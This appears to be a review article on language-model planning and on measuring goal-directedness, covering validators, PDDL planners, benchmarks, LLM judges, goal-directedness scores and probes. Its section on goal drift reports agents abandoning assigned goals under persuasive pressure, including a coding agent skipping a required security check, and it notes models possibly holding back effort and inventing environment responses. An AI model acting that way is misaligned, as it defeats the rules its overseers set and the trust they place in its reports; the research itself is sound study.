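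On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, in which connected nodes need different colours, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct colourings.

Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matches the best classical planners, so the claim that models can't plan is out of date. Reasoning models also test and repair their drafts before answering, which makes the claim that models can't check plans at least too strong.

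The argument about reliability still holds because it doesn't depend on how good the model is. If a model is right 97% of the time, its user doesn't know which 3% of its plans are wrong, but a validator can identify them with very little computation. When the validator rejects a plan, the software can also prompt the model again, which helps if a new attempt is likely to avoid the old mistake.

In practice, failures tend to repeat. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model 102 Blocksworld problems from the planning competition. Whenever a validator rejected its plan, the model started again from scratch, for up to three minutes per problem. It solved 65 problems, with a median of two attempts. On the other 37, it made a median of 15 attempts, all wrong.

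A validator also needs a correct formal description of the problem. Benchmarks come with one, but for other problems somebody has to write it. Kambhampati and colleagues suggested that models could draft the description and people correct it. More recent systems produce it without human correction.

### Leaving the search to a planner

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites a task as a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, and then as PDDL. A planner then searches for a plan. The model uses the error messages to choose a specialised prompt (for repairing syntax, for instance) and correct the PDDL, up to four times. These success rates are averaged over three runs of 50 problems. The first four tests come from PlanBench and the other three from Google's Natural Plan collection.

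| Test | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
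| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

On the PlanBench tests, the planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no difference to Gemini's. This is probably because GPT-5.4 ran with little or no written reasoning, so the planner did work that the model would otherwise have done in text. GPT-5.4 is probably not that much worse than Gemini at planning, since it averaged 28% on these four tests without the planner, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77%.

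GPT-5.4 seems to fail at trip planning mostly because it counts travel days differently from the answer key. The key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, whereas La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city of departure. A planner can't correct this, because it uses whichever convention the model wrote into the PDDL.

The planner can even make results worse. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A model that can already solve a puzzle gains little from translating it for the planner, and it may make a mistake in the translation.

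Translation becomes more reliable when software checks each piece as the model writes it. Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, had models add objects, initial facts and goals through commands. The software rejects a command that doesn't fit the domain, such as a goal about an object that the model hasn't declared, and shows the updated problem after every change. On 2,550 problems from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers, two open models made far fewer errors this way than when they wrote the whole PDDL file:

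| Model | Wrong translations, whole file | Wrong translations, commands |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 7.06% | 0.24% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.53% | 0.59% |

The checks seem to matter more for accuracy than working in small steps. GPT-OSS often declared a complete problem in one command, and runs that used this command were 99.5% accurate. The software rejected 1,612 commands, 43% of which would have made the translation wrong. The model also had to compare its translation with the request before the planner could run, and this corrected a wrong translation in 2.7% of runs. That is several times the final error rate, so the models' checks of their own work were evidently useful, although Saraiva and Kirste consider such corrections rare.

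Seven of the 21 remaining wrong translations still led to valid plans, presumably because the plans didn't depend on the faulty facts. The translation was also fairly easy, because the researchers supplied the domain file and generated the English from templates that follow the PDDL closely.

Models do worse when they have to write the rules too. *LAPI(S)2* (Musumeci, Drid and colleagues) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 140 problems from seven competition domains. After repairs, every plan was valid under the model's own PDDL, but only 73% ran in a simulator with the true rules. The share was 90% in Blocksworld and 35% in Storage, a domain about moving crates.

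The 73% result required feedback from the true simulator. Without it, no plan ran, and the researchers report that none ran either when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 planned directly. The fact that strong models all failed completely suggests that their actions didn't match the simulator's definitions, rather than that their plans made no sense.

### Acting one step at a time

Göbel and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 solve their Blocksworld problems inside a simulator. The model chose one action at a time and saw the resulting state. It could also ask for a list of legal actions or start again. It solved 68 problems this way and 65 when it wrote whole plans, a difference that could easily be chance because each problem was run only once. Fast Downward solved 87. The model used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution in the simulator as it did when writing whole plans.

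The researchers suggest that the feedback wasn't informative enough. A programming agent can learn from a compiler error what is wrong with its code, whereas the simulator only shows the new state and whether the goal has been reached, so the model has to judge for itself whether it is getting closer. The time limit probably mattered too. Some of these problems need hundreds of actions, each with its own call to the simulator, and 28 of the 34 failures were timeouts.

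In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, acting step by step made results much worse. When agents had to act, with an illegal action ending the attempt, no setup solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks. The best setup that wrote complete plans solved 78%. The rules of the test don't explain the drop, because an agent could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out. The agents could also look at the current state at any time, but did so before only 7% of their actions.

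Having a second copy of the model review every action didn't help, probably because it read the same history and couldn't look at the state either. The researchers recommend using a validator to intercept illegal actions instead of relying on the model to check for them. They chose models without a separate reasoning stage, such as GPT-4o, so newer agents may make fewer mistakes.

Acting has a clearer advantage when some facts are hidden. In a PDDL state, a door the model hasn't seen yet is the same as no door. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of dealing with this. In one task, the agent has to fetch a coin from a known room but doesn't know how the nine rooms connect. A cautious agent plans only with connections it has seen. A bold one guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin, and replans when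 a guess proves wrong.

Cautious and bold agents usually reached the coin about equally often. The cautious agents had far fewer failed attempts, while the bold ones needed about 40% fewer calls to the model. The bold agents saved that many calls only when they had statistics about the layout, for example that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. The models tended to write these probabilities into the PDDL as certainties. The experiment used accurate statistics, so it doesn't show how badly a bold agent would do with misleading ones.

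### Recognising that a task is impossible

A planner can prove that a problem has no solution by searching every reachable state. A validator checks only the plan it is given, so it can't rule out that another plan would work, and the model has to decide when to stop proposing plans.

Models can fail to recognise that a task is impossible, or wrongly decide that a solvable one is. The models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely recognised an impossible task, but they wrongly gave up on a solvable one in only 1 of 1,440 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, declared six of its Blocksworld problems unsolvable when it worked in the simulator. It had found valid plans for four of them when it wrote whole plans. The other two must also have solutions, because any Blocksworld problem can be solved by first putting every block on the table.

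It also matters why a task is impossible. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested plans for everyday uses of software tools, such as browsing the web or answering questions about images. They took 100 tasks and made each of them impossible in four ways. The models correctly refused this often:

| What makes the task impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
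|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| Missing tool | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| Missing image or video | 89% | 16% | 53% |

A model can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice missing information, it has to work out what the task requires and see that the text doesn't include it. The large differences between these 2025 models suggest that training can change this behaviour.

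### When the model has to find the actions

In a formal puzzle, the model receives every action, a complete initial state and an exact goal. In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench despite its name, the model isn't given a list of the available tools and has to search for them by describing what it needs. The benchmark has 1,665 tools for an imaginary retail business, including one that takes the names of a product and a store and returns whether the product is in stock. Even the shortest solutions to its 327 tasks take five to nine tool calls.

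Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1%, GPT-5.4 51.9% and GPT-5.4 Mini 3.1%. The better models more often searched backward, looking for a tool that could produce the information they needed. Weak models mostly searched forward, looking for ways to use the information they already had. Llama 3.1 8B, which answered no questions correctly, made about 17 forward searches for every backward one.

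In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the model obtained something useful, then made a tool call that didn't help and never made progress again. When a failing model made an unhelpful call, it had already found a better tool in 78% of cases.

The researchers also disabled some of the tools, always leaving at least one way to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route remained and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. Tools that failed silently did more harm than tools that returned an error message. A tool that failed silently might return "tuna" as the status of a refund, and the models sometimes passed such values to the next tool.

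Telling the models only that an answer was wrong helped little here. When a model was about to give an incorrect answer, the software prompted it to continue exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five percentage points. The model still had to work out which of its many calls had gone wrong.

The scores are fairly trustworthy, because each answer depends on made-up database values that a model can't guess, and the software checks that the answer came from a tool. It is less certain how well the scores predict performance in a real business, since language models wrote the tools, the records and the questions.

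### Plans that only a judge can grade

When the goal is loosely stated, no validator can decide whether a plan is good, so researchers usually have another language model grade it, but the grades can be unstable. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare answers with reference solutions, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate on one test varied by 12 points. The answer key also lists only one answer for some calendar problems that have several correct ones. A validator could have graded the PlanBench tasks exactly.

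Sun and colleagues also use a model as judge, in a collection of 4,209 cases. The judge graded GPT-5's complete plans as correct for 74.5% of tasks and its next steps as correct in 77.4% of partly finished ones, compared with 19.5% and 57.6% for GPT-4o. Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones lowered GPT-5's score for next steps from 85.3% to 78.7%. Its score for complete plans, which offer more opportunities to pick a wrong tool, fell further, from 77.3% to 55.4%.

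In one experiment, the researchers compared the judge's grades with the results when a model carried out the plans. Gemini 3 Pro criticised another model's plan using a fixed list of error types, and that model revised it. On tasks with simulated customers, the judge considered 43.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans correct before revision and 83.5% after, but the average reward for carrying them out rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Since the judge looks for the same types of error as the critic, the revisions may have suited the judge better than they suited the task.

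The same caution applies to evidence that models can improve plans by criticising them without outside help. Six open models raised their scores for complete plans by 13 to 29 points when they were given a list of error types. Without the list, their scores changed by between −5 and +7 points, and the models usually made their next steps worse when they revised them.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests the stage of military planning in which planners work out what the problem is, before they plan any sequence of actions. The model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis, some of them contradictory, and writes a brief on the tasks, constraints, risks and open questions. A judge then checks the brief against requirements written by experts. The ten scenarios have 1,257 requirements in total.

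The best of the 20 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. On average, the 16 models in the main comparison included 58% of the points that a single document states outright, 49% of those that combine several facts, and 33% of those a planner has to infer. They were especially weak at anticipating which decisions the commander would face. At least 60% of the missed points were left out entirely, and such omissions are hard to spot in a fluent brief without a list of the expected points.

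Experts disagree about these grades. Four military planners who graded the same sample had an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Adding the judge as a fifth grader lowered the score only to 0.41. A judge from another company ranked the models in almost the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than any single grade, although neighbouring models are too close to separate. MA-Bench includes no briefs by human planners, so it is unknown how many items an expert would cover within the same 3,000-word limit.

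## Measuring goal-directed behaviour

Validators and judges grade a model's output, but the grade doesn't show how much of its ability the model used. A weak model can fail even when it uses all of its ability, and a strong model can pass an easy test with little effort. Counting successes is therefore not enough to measure *goal-directedness*, and researchers have proposed several other ways to measure it.

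### Performance relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares a model's actual performance with random behaviour and with the best performance that its own abilities allow:

$$GD = \frac{R_{actual} - R_{random}}{R_{achievable} - R_{random}}$$

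Each $R$ is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A negative score means it did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers misjudged its abilities.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, which are 5.5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 9.5 cm high. Two blocks picked at random give 15 cm on average, and the best pair gives 18.5 cm. The model can't measure perfectly, so even if it were as careful as possible, its towers would average 18 cm. They actually average 17 cm, so its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) ≈ 0.67. A second model measures so badly that its best possible average is 16.5 cm. It achieves that average, so it scores 1 even though its towers are lower than the first model's.

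### The block-building tests

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 or earlier in a version of Blocksworld where the blocks have different heights. There were four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks, then build the tallest tower from two of them.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
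- *Plan and execute*: do the same, but also build the towers step by step. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupts the task.
- *Combined*: plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance.

Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If the model measures each block once, a 9 cm block will measure shorter than an 8 cm block about 20% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each block reduces this to about 5%. The prompt explicitly allowed unlimited measurements.

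The researchers tested the parts of each task separately to find out what a model could achieve. In the tallest-tower task, they asked the model to work out the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of this size to the real heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and calculated their real combined height. For the other tasks, they also tested how many arrangements the model could list, how accurately it compared them and how well it could build a given one.

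Most models scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness, on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the two tasks that involved measuring, their shortfall was so small that it may not be real. GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

All the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, although no block was that tall.

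A model can take fewer measurements without making less effort, because only the two tallest blocks matter for the tallest tower. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two once, and built the best tower. The score allows for this because it depends on the finished towers. Most models built worse towers than they could have, given how well they could measure.

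The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a separate test where a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But all of these tests involve stacking blocks, so they don't show that the ranking would hold for other kinds of work.

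### Other explanations for the shortfall

The score is accurate only if the estimate of what a model could achieve is accurate. That estimate assumes a model that can do each part of a task can also combine them. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, reports that agents often fail the whole task even when they make most of their tool calls correctly. Under Everitt's formula, such a failure would count as a lack of goal-directedness.

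Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the tasks, although in three of the four they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. To test whether the longer text of a full task was hurting performance, the researchers had the Gemini models do all the parts one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so long text is unlikely to be the main cause of the weaker results there. But the researchers told the models what to do next and let them finish each part, so the models may still have had trouble coordinating the parts on their own.

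The estimate also assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks. If a model holds back on those too, the researchers underestimate its ability and its score comes out too high. A model may also have other goals from its training, such as keeping answers short, that conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model with a low score therefore pursues the assigned goal weakly, but it may still have other goals.

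Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they stayed well below what it could have achieved. Telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in five models of about the same age. Describing a task as pointless reliably led to shorter and worse answers, whereas promises of money and other encouragement helped only in some cases. Their study didn't separate effort from ability, and a language model graded the effort.

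Nobody seems to have published results on Everitt's score for current reasoning models. Everitt and colleagues tried some early reasoning models but left them out because the models often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

Later studies offer only indirect evidence. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a test of AI research skills, describes an agent that stopped a ten-hour training run to look for a faster method, although the agent had about 21 hours left. This looks like impatience, but the agent may have misjudged its chances of finding a faster method.

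In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), models played the board game Risk and wrote a plan for each turn. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the objective, compared with 4.1 on other turns. However, most of these plans were Gemini's, and it mentioned the objective more often when it was already close to winning, so the plans may not have caused the gains. A model can also pursue an objective without writing it down.

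Models differ from people even more when they have to choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People gradually explored a variety of goals, while most of the models either kept using the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly.

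### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time.

An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's goal would give each direction a probability of 50%. One who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese can do better by giving the direction of the cheese a probability of 80%. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the predicted probability:

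$$MEG = \max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(a \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the mouse's move, $s$ is what it sees and $n$ is the number of possible moves. Each $q$ predicts how a system with this goal would behave at some level of competence, with no assumptions beyond the goal and that level, which is why the measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For the mouse, the best prediction gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a blind guess. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

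MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and that the score is 0 for any goal the system can't influence. Researchers can also apply the measure without knowing the goal, by searching a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. Everitt's formula can't be used this way because it starts from a goal the researchers have assigned. MacDermott and colleagues have so far demonstrated their measure only in small artificial environments.

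The two measures can disagree sharply. This table applies both to the mouse, counting +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't:

| Mouse | MEG | Everitt's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees well, always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Sees well, goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Sees badly, and 80% is the best it can do | 0.19 | 1 |
| Sees well, moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Sees well, always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | −1 |

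The mouse in the last row scores as high on MEG as the mouse in the first row because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign to the score when the results are worse than chance would fix this.

The third row illustrates Everitt's objection that earlier measures mix up ability and goal-directedness. But the score depends on what the observer knows about the mouse's beliefs. It is 0.19 if the observer predicts the mouse's moves from the real position of the cheese. If the observer instead predicts them from where the mouse *thinks* the cheese is, and the mouse always goes there, the score is 0.69.

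### Drifting away from the goal

A model can also gradually stop pursuing its assigned goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt assigned a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then received news articles and stakeholder emails containing arguments for a different goal, such as profit, but no instructions to switch goals.

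The drift score is the share of the budget that the model invests in suitable stocks without pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

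Pursuing profit temporarily and then returning to low emissions was harder for the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did this almost perfectly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought unsuitable new ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The models usually drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions can't explain most of the drift. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant.

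Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

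Some of the other models recognised the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In the version with a temporary goal, for example, they invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that a single drift score hides the difference between an agent that loses its goal and one that keeps the goal but loses track of which objects it applies to. Unclear instructions can also cause behaviour that looks like drift. GPT-5 mini returned fully to its goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included the stocks the model already held.

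Drift is also more likely when the assigned goal conflicts with values from training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow, and put arguments against the rule in the code comments. When the rule was to skip a repeated security check to save time, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Agents generally kept to rules that favoured security, even when the comments contained arguments for convenience.

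Some of the comments looked like warnings from a security reviewer or the legal department, and a conscientious employee might have obeyed them too. Whether obeying them counts as drift depends on what the person who set the rule would have wanted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that the field still has no standard way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation.

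### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A wrong move can come from a different goal or from a mistaken belief about the situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that these causes are easier to tell apart in animals. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the goal and the belief.

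In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to read the beliefs from the model's activations. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids, some open and some full of walls, that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and chose one move at a time. The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal.

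The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance didn't change significantly. This suggests that its moves depended on the layout of the task and not on a fixed bias, such as a bias towards moving right.

The researchers also added keys. When the model needed a key to open a locked door blocking its way, it reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often in these grids than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each,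 the difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained keys and doors at length and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that follows this advice too literally would collect useless keys.

To read the model's beliefs, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model started reasoning. For each square, the probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, and it was correct about 70% of the time. The resulting map was coarse. It often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and showed the walls poorly, but its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average.

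Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves would have been correct if this map were accurate:

| Grid size | Correct on the real grid | Correct on the decoded map | Mistaken moves that were correct on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

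On average, 58% of the mistaken moves were correct on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is suggestive, but the 58% is hard to interpret without a chance level. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make some mistakes look correct. The real grid also explains the model's moves better overall than the map does, averaging 87% against 82.5%. If the map showed what the model believed, it should explain the moves better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this result to using a single best guess for each position. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier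 for any move to count as correct.

### Plans before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Their best probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning worked better. The probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

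The decoded map's accuracy changed similarly, falling from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the whole grid to the next move. The evidence for longer plans is fairly weak because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares. A probe that detected only the general direction of the goal could therefore do far better than random guessing.

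As in the experiments on latent planning, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information it finds. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. In 456 attempts, replacing them in a single layer never changed the model's move.

Replacing the model's activations in all layers at once changed its move, but according to the paper's main text, only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing them at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing them at the token before the answer may simply copy the decision for that grid. The map came from activations at other tokens, so it remains unclear whether the model relies on the map when choosing a move.

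These results cover only one fairly small model, which used little reasoning and saw the whole grid. In preliminary tests with partly hidden grids, even GPT-5.1 backtracked unnecessarily and walked towards known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left those grids out because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

### Are goals only in the eye of the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

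Much of their case is that it's hard to say exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat now or save the cheese for later. The mouse would make the same run with any of these goals, so we can't tell from the run which one it has. The problem gets worse when several agents respond to each other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, a second mouse can't tell whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott's measure avoids these multi-agent cases by treating the system as a single agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically.

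Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a network can reveal its goal, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, since a network's activations during a task may reveal more than its weights. But Arghal's probes don't show that a model is pursuing a goal, because they were used to find the position of a goal already stated in the prompt, and a model might represent that position even if it only had to describe the grid.

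People also readily see goals in behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which simple moving patterns gave observers the impression of purposeful behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises studies of deceptive AI for often using words like "willing" and "understand" when their results don't justify it.

One reply is that a measure can be useful even if goals have no independent existence. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. They prefer to study how agents behave in realistic simulations, which doesn't require deciding what goals the agents have.

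A stronger reply, from *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), is that if we can't explain a system's behaviour without treating it as an agent, this is good evidence that it is one. Rajcic and Søgaard would presumably answer that several incompatible descriptions can predict the same behaviour equally well, so successful prediction doesn't show which of them is true.

However, researchers can often separate such descriptions by changing the situation. In Arghal's grids, an agent that wanted to reach the goal and one that wanted to collect the key first would have behaved identically as long as a locked door blocked the way. Without the door, only the second would go for the key, and GPT-OSS-20B left it alone in 83% of runs. An observer still has to choose which goals to compare, but that choice doesn't determine what the agent does when the door is gone.
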